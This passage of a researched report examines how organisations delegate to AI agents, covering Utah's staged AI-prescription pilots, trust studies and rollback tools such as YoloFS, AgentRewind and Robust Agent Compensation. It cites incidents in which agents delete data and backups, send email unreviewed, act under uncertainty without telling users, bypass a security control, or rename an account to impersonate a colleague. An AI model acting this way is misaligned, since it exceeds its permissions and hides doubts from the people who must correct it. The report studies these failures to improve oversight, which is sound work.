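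People can also change how they check an agent's work. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a stage at which programmers hand over a whole task, with a clear goal and a definition of when it is done. They then rely on evidence the agent produces, such as passing tests and screenshots, more than on watching each step. An agent that handles refunds for a shop has no equally good test to show that a refund was owed.

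### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot that applies such stages to medicine. Nolla Health's app, Nolla Derm, prescribes acne treatments to adults who fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. It prescribes only treatments applied to the skin and does not treat severe acne. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system can select only from treatments approved in advance.

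For the first 100 patients, doctors approve every prescription before the patient receives it. From the 101st to the 500th patient, the system issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews each one afterwards. After that, doctors review only a sample, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system passed to a person.

Accounts of how the prescriptions are reviewed differ. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company's plan, which has two doctors independently approve each early prescription, followed by reviews at least weekly in the middle stage and a 10% sample each month in the last. ASCO AI in Oncology reports approval by one doctor, then daily reviews, then a weekly sample. The ABC account is probably more reliable because it quotes the company.

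The company says the pilot's first two stages will last at least four and eight weeks, so with a start on 5 October the last stage could begin no earlier than 28 December. Moving to each new stage also requires 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

These targets are less demanding than they sound because the samples are small. If doctors agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 89% to 98%. If none of 100 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 3%, by the same rule that Kalra and Paddock used for driverless cars. With 500 patients, the limit falls to 0.6%. In the first stage, doctors also correct the system's mistakes before they reach patients, so a clean record there is the combined result of the system and the doctors.

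Sampling can miss rare errors. If five of the next 1,000 prescriptions are wrong, a random 10% sample has only a 41% chance of including any of them, and the doctor must then recognise the error. Reviewing every reported side effect will catch some of the errors that sampling misses, but not a treatment that fails to work for a patient who gives up on it.

Agreement with doctors is also an imperfect measure of being right, since doctors disagree with one another. Doctronic's AI handles renewals of existing prescriptions in an earlier Utah pilot. According to slides from the State of Utah, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed among themselves. The required level of agreement also varies between pilots. The Utah Department of Commerce asks Legion, a company in another renewal pilot, for more than 98% over its first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000. Nolla has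 to reach 95%, and says that clinicians agreed with over 96% of its system's recommendations before the launch.

How an error can be corrected depends on the stage. In the first stage, a doctor who rejects a bad prescription prevents the error. In the second, the patient may have been using the cream for several days before a doctor sees the case. She can stop using it, and most irritation will pass, which is partly why acne is a safer place to start than heart medicine. The company chose acne because it is "well understood, low risk". Its record with creams would not justify the same freedom with drugs whose harm is harder to reverse.

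The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which lasts 12 months, says that it is not a state endorsement of the product. It also forbids the company to disclaim liability in its terms of use for harm that the AI's outputs cause. A patient who knows little about the system can therefore still seek compensation in law if it harms them.

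A planned sequence of stages can also stall. Doctronic's pilot began in January 2026, and its first phase requires a licensed practitioner to authorise every request. Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page written about three months later, mentions neither serious safety incidents nor robust evidence of benefit. In April the state's medical licensing board recommended suspending the programme, arguing that renewals need a fresh clinical assessment. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that the pilot was still in its first phase in November, so the state had kept the approval step through ten months without a reported disaster.

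Utah is now considering a permanent law. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a draft of 24 November defines meaningful review as a licensed provider's evaluation of a specific output for a specific patient before the patient receives it. The reviews in Nolla's second and third stages would not meet that definition, however carefully doctors carried them out.

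### What organisations say and what they run

Few other organisations publish their stages in such detail, so evidence about the rest comes from surveys, which often ask different questions. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025* surveyed 1,993 people in mid-2025. Of these, 23% said their organisation was scaling up an AI agent system somewhere in the business, and another 39% said it had begun experimenting. No more than 10% reported scaling agents in any single business function, such as IT or marketing, so a company can count as a user of agents even if only one department runs one.

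Gerut (2025), in *The race to deploy an AI workforce faces one important trust gap*, reports a similar pattern among 180 companies whose executives spoke with Dev Rishi of the security company Rubrik. About half were building prototypes, 25% were moving agents into production, 13% were scaling them up and 12% had no AI projects. None had reached Rishi's final stage, fully autonomous AI. He said companies were struggling to move from agents that look things up to agents that act, and blamed concerns about security and governance. The companies were not a random sample, and Rishi's employer sells security products, but an executive at the credit-reporting company Experian described the same worry at the same event. She said some executives want to know what they can fall back on when something goes wrong.

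These deployment figures don't measure trust. Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of software developers asked about both use and trust, though it covered AI tools in general, not only agents. In a year, the share using or planning to use the tools rose from 76% to 84%, while the share who distrusted the accuracy of their output rose from 31% to 46%. Developers may have adopted the tools to save time or because employers expected it, and may have noticed more mistakes as they used them more.

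Deployment also shows little about how much an organisation relies on an agent. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al., 2025) surveyed 306 people who build or work with agents. Of the agents in use, 68% took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 74% of the teams relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. All these surveys date from 2025, and more companies have probably deployed agents since. How many actions an agent may take before someone checks it, and which actions it may take without approval, would be better measures of reliance than whether a company has an agent.

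## Whether reversible actions are trusted more

An online shop that can reverse its agent's mistakes has a reason to let the agent do more without approval. It is hard to tell whether people do give agents more freedom when actions are reversible, because irreversible actions usually differ from reversible ones in several other ways.

### Five tasks for an agent

*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) describes a study of 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech. The students used OpenClaw, the agent that cleared out Summer Yue's inbox. All had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw. In sessions of about 45 minutes, each student gave the agent the same five tasks in the same order, working with invented files and a test email account.

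After each task, the students rated seven things from 1 to 5: how well the task had gone, how useful the agent was, how much they trusted it, how much supervision it needed, how well they had understood beforehand what it would do, how much they wanted it to ask first, and how much they wanted to check the result themselves. The table gives the average ratings most relevant here, with the researchers' labels for each task.

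| Task | Stakes | Label | Success | Trust | Wish for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | Low | Reversible | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | Irreversible | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | Reversible | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | Reversible | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
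| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | High | Irreversible | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The students wanted approval far more for the email than for any other task. They also trusted the agent less with it than with the file search, the internship offers or the submission check, by margins that chance is unlikely to explain. The submission check had the highest stakes, but the students rated it much like the low-stakes tasks. Pochampally and colleagues infer that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others, and that high stakes alone do not have this effect.

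### Delegation regret

OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the students first. All 20 objected to this in their written comments, and 18 wanted a preview, although most thought the email was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret, in which the user accepts the quality of the work but wishes the agent had asked first.

The researchers define the regret as a response to actions the user had not authorized. That doesn't quite fit the email, since the task was to write and send it. One student acknowledged telling the agent to send it, but still wrote that "there should exist a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions". Apparently the student had agreed to the agent sending an email, but wanted to approve this particular one before it was sent.

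The regret also doesn't depend entirely on irreversibility. In the planning task, eight students were surprised that the agent had saved the schedule as a file, even though a file is easy to delete. One student complained that the agent hadn't mentioned saving it.

Complaints outside the laboratory follow a similar pattern. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used an AI model to find 6,623 descriptions of agent failures in Reddit posts. In 276 of them, an agent had taken a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking, and in 81 it had asked when it should have continued. People may be more likely to post about a deleted folder than about an unnecessary question, so the ratio is only a rough guide to which bothers them more.

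To isolate delegation regret, an experiment has to keep the quality of the work constant. The Virginia Tech study doesn't, because the email also got the lowest rating for success. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) has a more suitable design. Its participants read logs of simulated weeks and rate their trust on days 2, 4 and 7. In one log, the agent repeatedly acts when it should have waited for approval. Every task still ends correctly, so a drop in trust in that log can't come from poor results.

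### What else set the email apart

Comparing the email with the submission check can't isolate the effect of reversibility, because the researchers labelled both tasks irreversible. The label fits the submission check only if it refers to what might happen later, since OpenClaw didn't submit anything. It identified the final version of the assignment and looked for missing materials, and the student could check its answer before using it. The agent only gave advice in that task but took action in the email task, which may be enough to explain why students wanted approval for the email.

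The email also had an outside reader, and a clumsy message to a professor is embarrassing even if a correction follows. The email task's lower success rating, 3.70 against 4.80, may explain part of the lower trust. Every student did the email task second, just after a harmless file search, and the contrast may have made it more surprising. The students knew that the message went only to a test account, so they were presumably rating how they would feel about a real one.

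Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that the two tasks differ in several ways, and claim only that high stakes are not enough to produce the reaction to the email. Even this claim depends on counting the submission check as high-stakes, although the agent could not submit the wrong file.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

The researchers call for a factorial experiment, which varies each property independently. Suppose an agent moves a meeting in a calendar. For half of the participants the calendar is private, and for the other half a professor sees the change. Within each half, some participants can restore the old entry and others can't. The effect of reversibility is the difference in trust between those two groups, averaged over the private and visible calendars.

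A third variation would have the agent either move the meeting or only recommend a new time. The questions in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of AI advisors, would be useful here. Participants say separately whether they would consult an advisor, let it draft a message for review, or let it act for them. The study varies the advisors' decisions and reasons, but not whether anyone can undo the result.

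The experiment would need many more than 20 people. If each participant saw one version and the ratings varied about as much as at Virginia Tech, it would need roughly 280 people to have a good chance of detecting a 0.3-point difference in trust. The definition of reversibility would also be a problem. Waghmare and Sufi's strict requirements exclude any change that an outsider has seen, so moving a meeting is never fully reversible once the professor has seen it move. The experiment can vary whether someone can restore the calendar, but the professor would still know that the meeting had moved.

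No published study appears to have tested this with AI agents, and the closest studies of behaviour disagree. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, by Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, a household robot made odd requests of visitors who were waiting for a friend. It asked them to throw away the friend's unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, pick up the friend's laptop and log in with the friend's password. Visitors' willingness to comply depended on the kind of request, including whether they could reverse its effects. *Faulty Robot HRI Study*, a student replication, summarises the original finding as people cooperating less with tasks that were irrevocable or possibly harmful.

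Those two properties are hard to separate because there were only four requests, which also differed in how much they invaded the friend's privacy. The visitors were also carrying out the robot's requests, which is the reverse of delegation. *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) reports that 26 of the 40 said they were simply following instructions.

*Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026) found no such caution among users of an AI assistant. The study logged how 73 students completed 16 tasks in a program for managing a website, such as writing posts and deleting users. Fifty of the students had an assistant that could do the work on request. If people avoid delegating what they can't undo, these students should have used it least for deletions, but they sent it an average of 0.39 messages per deletion, the same as for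 looking things up, and 0.25 per update. Chance could explain the differences between kinds of task, whereas differences between individual students accounted for about half of the variation.

This is weak evidence that reversibility doesn't matter. Students who worried about a deletion might have sent more messages to make sure the assistant had the right record, and those messages would have counted as extra reliance. The students also had little to lose by deleting strangers' accounts from a test system. Dizon and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

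### Forecasts, shopping and photographs

Research on other kinds of decisions has produced firmer results, but on slightly different questions. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, participants who could adjust a model's forecasts chose the model more often and performed better as a result.

Adjusting a forecast before it counts is more like editing an agent's draft than reversing its action. It gives people control, which they may want for its own sake. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) lists a desire for agency among the reasons people reject algorithms. An undo button provides both control and recovery, while a bank that automatically repays a mistaken charge provides only recovery. Comparing people's willingness to delegate under these two arrangements would help show whether they value control or recovery.

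Shops' return policies are closer to real recovery, since the customer buys first and reverses the purchase later. *The Effect of Return Policy Leniency on Consumer Purchase and Return Decisions* (Janakiraman, Syrdal and Freling, 2016) combined the results of 21 papers. It compared policies by time limit, amount refunded, effort required, goods covered, and whether customers got cash or only an exchange. Lenient policies increased purchases more than they increased returns.

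This supports the idea that people are more willing to start something when they can undo it. But a generous return policy may also persuade customers that the goods are reliable, since a shop with poor products could not afford one. An undo button might likewise suggest that an agent's maker is confident in it, even to customers who never expect to use the button. The comparison with returns also fails when an agent's error affects other people. A customer who returns a coat gets her money back, but a shop that reverses an agent's mistaken price change has not compensated the buyers who saw it.

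People who value the chance to change their minds don't necessarily benefit from it. In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) studied photography students who chose which of their prints to keep. Only some could change their choice later. The students expected this to make no difference to how much they liked the prints, but those who could change their minds liked theirs less. Most participants in a related experiment still wanted the option to change. The explanation is that people normally come to appreciate what they are stuck with, and being able to change the choice interferes with this.

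The finding concerns how much people liked a photograph, not how much they trusted the person who printed it, so it doesn't predict that users will trust a reversible agent less. It does matter for how researchers measure the effect, because someone might delegate more when they can undo the result, yet feel less settled about it afterwards. A satisfaction survey could then miss the increase in delegation.

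### Believing that an error is recoverable

People can only decide whether to delegate based on what they believe about recovery, which may differ from the recovery actually available after an error. In the Replit case, Jason Lemkin believed the rollback didn't work, but it did. The founder of PocketOS didn't know that his token permitted deletions, and he had less protection than he thought.

In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested how much the way an interface presents recovery affects trust. They had 37 people, mostly students and researchers, supervise an agent through two interfaces. The agent's steps and errors came from the same recordings in both. One was a chat window beside the agent's screen. The other was a control panel that showed what had changed and what had to stay the same, labelled actions as reversible, compensable or irreversible, and offered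 saved checkpoints and rollback.

Average trust was 5.54 out of 7 with the control panel and 4.36 with the chat window. Participants' sense that they could stop, redirect and correct the agent was also higher with the control panel, at 5.56 versus 4.63. Eleven participants used rollback at least once with the control panel, and two did with the chat window. But their attempts to correct the agent succeeded equally often at the point where they intervened, in 12 of 35 cases with each interface.

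People felt more in control with the control panel, but the equal success totals may not show whether it made them more effective. By the end of the tasks, 36 of the 37 participants had succeeded with exactly one of the two interfaces, which would almost never happen by chance. It could happen if each person got an easy problem with one interface and a hard one with the other, and the totals would then show little about either interface. The trust ratings do not have this problem, but the control panel combined so many features that nobody can attribute the increase in trust to rollback alone.

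Labelling an action "reversible" can raise users' trust even if the restoration fails. A company that wants calibrated trust should therefore let users practise a restoration before they depend on it.

### Whether an undo option makes people careless

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear the loss. The ability to undo an agent's actions creates a similar temptation. A manager who can reverse any refund may stop reviewing refunds before the agent issues them, or may give the agent disputed charges that she used to handle herself.

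Some of this would be sensible, because checking takes time and is less necessary when errors cost less. In the earlier cost example, the saving from raising the recovery rate from 95% to 99% disappears if reduced checking lets the error rate rise from 1% to about 4.2%, or if the manager starts delegating work in which an unrecovered error costs about $100,000 instead of $20,000. Smaller changes in behaviour would still leave the company better off. The saving is more likely to disappear if people who check less also find errors later, because the recovery rate then falls.

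There is little direct evidence on how people respond when actions can be reversed. The return-policy research fits the idea that easy reversal encourages people to take chances, since returns rose along with purchases. But in Britain, fraud losses fell after repayment became compulsory, although banks had also gained a stronger reason to stop fraud. Yang and colleagues' participants were not hastier with the control panel. They typically took 85 seconds to intervene, compared with 66 in the chat window, though the difference could be due to chance. They also had nothing of their own at risk.

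A better test would give everyone the same agent, plant a few errors in its work and randomly give some people an undo option. The researchers would record how long people read each action before accepting it, how many planted errors they noticed, and which new tasks they were willing to hand over. Telling only some of the people with the undo option that they have it would separate the effect of believing that actions can be undone from the effect of the option itself.

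The agent may become less careful too. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) reports tests in which agents worked from cut-off search results, so they could not be sure the information was complete. The agents acted more often when the action was reversible than when it was irreversible. In one version of the test, 12 of 13 agents acted, and 11 of those 12 told the user in no more than half of the runs in which they acted.

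It can be reasonable for an agent to act without asking first when someone can undo the action, but only if that person knows it may have been a mistake. If a refund agent cancels the wrong order and reports that it was unsure, an employee has a chance to restore the order the same day. If the agent doesn't report this, the deadline for restoring the order may pass before the customer complains.

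### Starting to delegate and continuing after an error

An undo option could affect people's willingness to start using an agent without affecting their trust in it after an error, or the reverse. The return-policy research is about the decision to buy, and the Virginia Tech students were new to delegating. People who have already dealt with an agent's mistakes may judge them differently.

Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users about 23 kinds of failure, with each person rating five. People who had experienced a failure considered it less serious than those who thought it plausible but had never experienced it, and their willingness to delegate again was about 0.9 points higher on a five-point scale. One participant, whose agent had changed more than requested, discarded the changes with Git, redid the work by hand and was still "somewhat likely" to delegate again.

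Experience may have taught these users that they could repair the damage. But the study recruited people who still used agents often, so anyone who had stopped using them after a disaster was unlikely to take part. It also didn't compare failures that people had reversed with failures they hadn't. The failure that most discouraged delegation was an agent bypassing a security control, which might alarm users even if it did no lasting damage.

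A successful rollback is evidence that the recovery system works, but not that the agent will make fewer mistakes. A shop manager who has restored an invoice that the refund agent deleted could reasonably think less of the agent and still let it edit invoices, while requiring approval for its emails about them, which can't be unsent.

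## How rollback works and where it fails

A manager who lets an agent edit invoices because she can restore them is relying on rollback software. This software uses four basic techniques, often in combination: saving copies, recording changes, holding changes back, and taking new actions that offset earlier ones. Programmers used all of these long before AI agents existed.

### Snapshots, logs, staging and compensation

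A snapshot is a saved copy of a system's state. A program copies the files or the database before the agent starts, or at regular intervals, and puts the copy back if something goes wrong. Nobody has to understand what the agent did, but restoring the snapshot also removes every other change made since it was taken. If the last snapshot dates from midnight, restoring it at noon loses the morning's work.

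A log of changes allows a more selective repair. Each time the agent changes something, the software records the old value and the new one, so it can later restore one old value and leave everything else alone. The software should write the log entry before the agent makes the change, because a crash between the two could otherwise leave an unrecorded change.

With staging, the agent works on a separate version of the data, and nothing reaches the real system until a person or a program accepts the result. Rejected work is easy to discard because the real system never changed. However, a staged change has no effect on anyone else, so an airline won't hold a seat for a booking that exists only in a travel agency's drafts.

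Compensating actions deal with changes that have already taken effect, often in another company's system. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to a 1987 paper by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem, who called it a saga. A database normally treats a group of changes as one transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. This works poorly for long jobs, which can slow down others who need the same data. A saga splits the job into smaller transactions that take effect immediately, and pairs each with an action that offsets it. If the fourth step fails, the system offsets the third, then the second, then the first. It works backwards because later steps often depend on earlier ones. For example, an airport transfer depends on a flight, so the system cancels the transfer first.

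### A trip without a hotel room

Suppose a travel agency's AI agent records a trip in the agency's database and books a flight for $400. It then requests a $300 hotel room, and the hotel's system replies that the request is pending. The agent charges the traveller's card $700 and emails her the itinerary without waiting for confirmation. An hour later, the hotel replies that it is full. The table shows what each technique could do, assuming the airline charges $50 to cancel.

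| Technique | What it restores | What it offsets | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot of the agency's database | The whole database as it was before the trip | Nothing | The flight, the charge and the email |
| Log of changes | The agency's record of this trip only | Nothing by itself, but it lists what needs offsetting | The flight, the charge and the email |
| Staging until the hotel confirms | Nothing, because the record, charge and email have not taken effect | Nothing | The flight, unless the airline agreed to hold the seat |
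| Compensating actions in reverse order | Nothing exactly | The email with a correction, the charge with a refund, the flight with a cancellation | The $50 fee, and anything the traveller did after reading the first email |

Restoring the snapshot alone would probably make matters worse. The database would no longer contain the airline's reference number, so an employee trying to cancel the flight would have to find the number elsewhere. An agent that started again from the restored database would see no booking and might make a second one.

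The agency would do better to combine the techniques. It could hold the charge and the email until the hotel confirmed, log what the airline had agreed to, and cancel the flight if the hotel refused.

### YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues, who collected the 290 reports of misused files, also built YoloFS, a filesystem that combines staging, a log and snapshots. A filesystem is the part of an operating system that stores and retrieves files, so YoloFS handles every change to a file, whichever command the agent uses to make it.

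When an agent changes a file, YoloFS puts the new version in a separate store and leaves the original alone. From then on the agent works with the new version. YoloFS also logs the change, including what was there before. After each command it marks a snapshot in the log and gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to any earlier snapshot. YoloFS keeps the abandoned attempt, so the user can still inspect it and the agent can go back to it. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and either applies them to the real files, which the agent cannot do itself, or discards them.

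Zhong and colleagues tested this with 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a code-formatting program also deleted two documentation files. Claude Code with YoloFS noticed the damage and reversed it in eight of the 11 tasks. In the other three it accepted the damage as normal. For example, it saw that a release script had deleted the source code folder and treated this as part of the release. The real files were still intact in all three cases, so a user could have rejected the changes. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user first in the other.

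YoloFS didn't interfere with ordinary work. On 112 routine file operations, Claude Code succeeded in 99% with YoloFS and 98% without it. It needed the user's input 0.4 times per task with YoloFS, compared with 0.9 without it.

The 11 projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code each, so a missing file was easy to spot. A program simulated the user, so the experiment can't show how often a real person would have caught the three errors that the agent accepted. The agent received both the list of changes and the ability to undo them, and the list may have helped just as much.

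YoloFS protects only files. It could restore the travel agency's documents but couldn't cancel the flight. It also can't make an agent forget a password it has read, so it prompts the user before the agent reads files outside the project.

### AgentRewind

An agent that rolls back its files with YoloFS still has the abandoned attempt in its context. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the context and files together each time the model makes a decision. An agent that gets stuck chooses an earlier point and writes a note about what went wrong. The system then restores both the context and files from that point and adds the note to the context.

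In one test, an agent had to repair a software library and catalogue a set of image files. The researchers had deliberately damaged six of the files and wanted them left unchanged. The agent chose a wrong setting, and the catalogue program overwrote all six. An agent that could only continue from that point recreated the files inexactly and failed. Another agent, which started over after each failure, lost its repairs every time and still hadn't finished after 26 restarts. An agent with AgentRewind returned to the point just before the catalogue step, kept its repairs, corrected the setting and finished the job.

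OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of 82 long engineering tasks when it could only continue, and 87.8% with AgentRewind. When 50 runs that had already failed were resumed both ways, 30% succeeded with AgentRewind and 8% by continuing.

When the researchers restored the agent's context but not its files, success fell to 43.9%, well below the rate for an agent with no rewind, presumably because the context described files that had since changed. Restoring the files but not the context gave 65.9%. Restoring both without the note gave 51.2%, so an agent that goes back without knowing why may do worse than one that carries on.

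These tests favoured recovery because, after each attempt, a program showed the agent the first requirement it had failed, whereas a travel agency may not learn of an error until the customer complains. The researchers also built the 82 tasks themselves. On an existing set, Terminal-Bench 2.0, the improvement was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%.

AgentRewind restores only the agent's context and working folder. It reuses the recorded results of steps before the chosen point instead of repeating them. If the agent booked a flight after that point, the booking still exists, but neither the restored files nor the restored context has any record of it. The agent's note is then the only protection against booking the flight twice.

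### STRATUS

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applies rollback to live cloud services that other people depend on. It uses a team of agents to detect, diagnose and repair faults in these services. A bad repair can turn a small fault into an outage, so STRATUS treats each repair as a transaction of at most 20 commands.

It first records the state of the service. As the repair agent works, the system places each change on a stack, a list from which the most recent item comes off first. It then compares the severity of the problem before and after the repair, using this formula:

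severity = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service guarantees + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights, *w*₁ to *w*₃, set how much each kind of problem counts. If severity is no higher after the repair than before, the repair stands. Otherwise an undo agent reverses each change in the stack. Suppose severity starts at 15. A repair that temporarily raises it to 22 but ends at 11 will stand, while one that ends at 30 will trigger the undo and return severity to 15.

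Chen and colleagues prove that an incident's severity, measured between repairs, never exceeds its starting level. Agents that only read data change nothing, repairs are kept only if they have not raised severity, and undoing a repair restores the earlier state. The proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time and that undo restores the earlier state exactly. A customer would especially want to know whether the second assumption holds. To make it more realistic, STRATUS blocks commands that cannot be undone and replaces some destructive ones, such as by moving a file to a backup volume when an agent tries to delete it. The researchers acknowledge that perfect undo is still difficult when a change affects data inside an application or interacts with an outside system.

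The guarantee also doesn't apply while a repair is running. If severity reaches 30 before the undo finishes, customers have still had a worse outage.

On two sets of test problems, STRATUS fixed at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier repair agents. The tests used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3, which newer models have long surpassed. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, found that the evidence for rollback and related practices in agent applications comes mainly from code repositories and test systems. It found only one study of such applications in production, not counting agents that operate clouds.

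### Robust Agent Compensation

The travel agency can't restore a snapshot of the airline's computers. Perera and colleagues built a system for this situation, Robust Agent Compensation, which runs a saga on the agent's behalf. It sits between the agent and its tools and follows a fixed procedure:

1. Before each tool call, it makes a log entry and marks the call as pending.
2. It runs the tool. If the call succeeds, it stores the result and marks the call as completed.
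3. If the call fails for an apparently temporary reason, it waits and tries again.
4. If the call still fails, it asks a language model to suggest an alternative tool.
5. If the alternative fails too, it goes through the completed calls, starting with the latest. For each one, it finds the compensating tool, takes details such as the booking reference from the log, and runs the tool.
6. It adds a summary of what happened to the agent's context. If a compensating call fails, it stops and reports the error.

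The system needs to know which tool offsets which, such as that cancelling a flight offsets booking one. The developer can list these pairs, or the maker of a tool can include them in its description. If neither has done so, the system uses a language model to look for a match. If it finds none, it treats the tool as having no side effects. That is reasonable for a tool that looks up departure times, but in the travel example the system might treat the email the same way. The traveller would then get her money back without a correction to the itinerary, unless the agent read the summary and decided to write one.

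The procedure also reverses everything in the log. It would cancel the flight when the hotel turned out to be full, even if the traveller would rather keep the flight and stay with a friend. Perera and colleagues leave partial rollback to future research.

In simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a phone company, agents using the system succeeded in 97%, 100% and 99% of tasks, compared with 82%, 90% and 45% for the same kind of agent without it. A task also counted as a success if the agent declined it and left no side effects. SagaLLM, an earlier system that plans the whole job in advance, did about as well on these tasks but used far more time and computing on harder ones.

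The test most like the failed trip asked an agent to book flights for three people. The third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the other two. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the system succeeded in two of three runs, while plain agents failed every time. With GPT-5.4, which the researchers chose as a stronger model, the system failed all three runs, and they suspect the model made up information. Three runs are too few to compare the two models, but they show that a fixed procedure can still fail when a language model supplies some of its steps.

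### POLAR

Robust Agent Compensation looks for a compensating action after a failure, while POLAR, Kang and colleagues' system for scoring each action's reversibility, looks for one before the agent acts.

A person first writes down which tools reverse or offset which others, and under what conditions. When the agent proposes an action, POLAR works backwards through these relations to find a sequence of steps that would undo it, and checks the conditions against current records. It blocks the action if it finds no complete sequence, or if the weakest step scores below 0.8.

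In the travel example, POLAR would block the email, which scores 0, but the agency needs to email itineraries to its customers. POLAR also made some models worse at completing tasks when Kang and colleagues tested it with six models on simulated airline, retail and telecom work. It raised the average completion score in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and task type. On airline tasks, the four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two strongest scored lower. On retail tasks, five of the six models did worse, and one fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

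A lower score doesn't prove that POLAR did more harm than good, because the score doesn't measure how much damage the blocked actions would have caused. An undo sequence that POLAR finds may still fail, because POLAR neither runs nor simulates it. The airline may accept cancellations when the agent books a flight but refuse them by the time the hotel replies.

### Recovery tools in everyday use

Most of these results come from tests that the systems' own designers set up. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, instead collected public reports of people using recovery tools in real work. The study covers approval steps, sandboxes and logs as well as rollback, across 38 harnesses and similar systems. Of 128 reports, 19 described a full recovery, 54 a partial one and 45 a failure, and ten were unclear.

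The tools that return a system to an earlier state had some of the worst results. Resuming from a checkpoint fully succeeded in one of 27 reports, and rollback in one of 15. Some users had to delete leftover lock files by hand before they could resume a session, and others lost their settings. Logs did better, with seven full recoveries in 25 reports and no outright failures, because people could use them to work out what had happened and fix it themselves.

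These figures aren't failure rates. For 98 of the 128 reports, the only evidence from users was on GitHub, where people usually write about a tool because it has broken. The study also records just one outcome for each combination of a system and a type of tool, so a rollback feature that worked a thousand times and failed once could appear as a single failure. Language models did most of the classification, and Hapuarachchi checked every final label.

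None of the 38 systems offered compensating actions, such as canceling a flight, for what an agent had done in outside systems. Two could clean up some of their own records after a failure. Hapuarachchi also examined 12 research systems, including Robust Agent Compensation, which he helped to write. Six described a way to compensate for outside effects, but he found no reports of anyone relying on their guarantees in real operation. A travel agency that adopted a popular harness in late 2026 would probably have had to build its own compensating actions.

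### Lost work and deleted backups

Some of the tools in Hapuarachchi's study worked as their makers intended, but the user still lost something. When a user of the programming agent Aider ran its undo command after a bad edit, the command also erased the user's own unsaved changes to the project. The tests with small files and databases showed how this happens, when restoring an old copy erased a second writer's work. In the harness Kilo Code, the revert command undid the main agent's edits but not those of the other agents it had started, which left the user with a mixture of old and new files.

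Rollback also fails if the agent can destroy the records that rollback depends on. At PocketOS, deleting the database also removed the backups the customer could see. Git has a similar weakness because it keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete. Git also doesn't track files outside the project or files the user has told it to ignore. A backup protects against an agent only if the agent's passwords and keys don't let it delete that backup.

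Even an intact snapshot can bring back things that someone removed for good reason. Suppose the travel agency discovers on Tuesday that its agent is issuing refunds carelessly and withdraws the agent's permission to issue them. If the agency restores Monday's snapshot on Wednesday, and the snapshot includes permissions, the agent can issue refunds again.

### Restoring a faulty plan

An agent that returns to an earlier state may make the same mistake again. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs in which several agents worked together, mostly on research questions. They identified the first error in each run and judged whether restoring the agents' own state to just before that error would have been enough.

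Local rollback would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, which the restored agents would have followed again. In the remaining four, the error had spread to shared information that local rollback doesn't restore.

The timing of errors makes rollback harder. In most of the sample, the first error typically came about a fifth of the way through the run, long before the failure was visible, so a snapshot from shortly before the visible failure would usually have contained the error already. In 68 of the 95 runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the end, but agents acted on it in only seven. When they tried a new plan or repeated a step, they never completely removed the original error.

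This fits the results for AgentRewind, which worked much better when the agent kept a note about the failed attempt after rolling back. It also suggests that someone should check the plan before restarting an agent, and look further back than the last step that seemed to go well.

An AI model made this study's judgements by reading records of the runs. The researchers didn't restore the agents and rerun them, so 35 is an estimate. In 92 of the runs, the agents also changed nothing in any shared or outside system. Restoring an agent's own state would probably be enough even less often for agents that send messages or spend money.

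Wang and colleagues describe one such run from a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Restoring the agent's context would let it ask again, but the account would still have the wrong name.

### Repeating a payment

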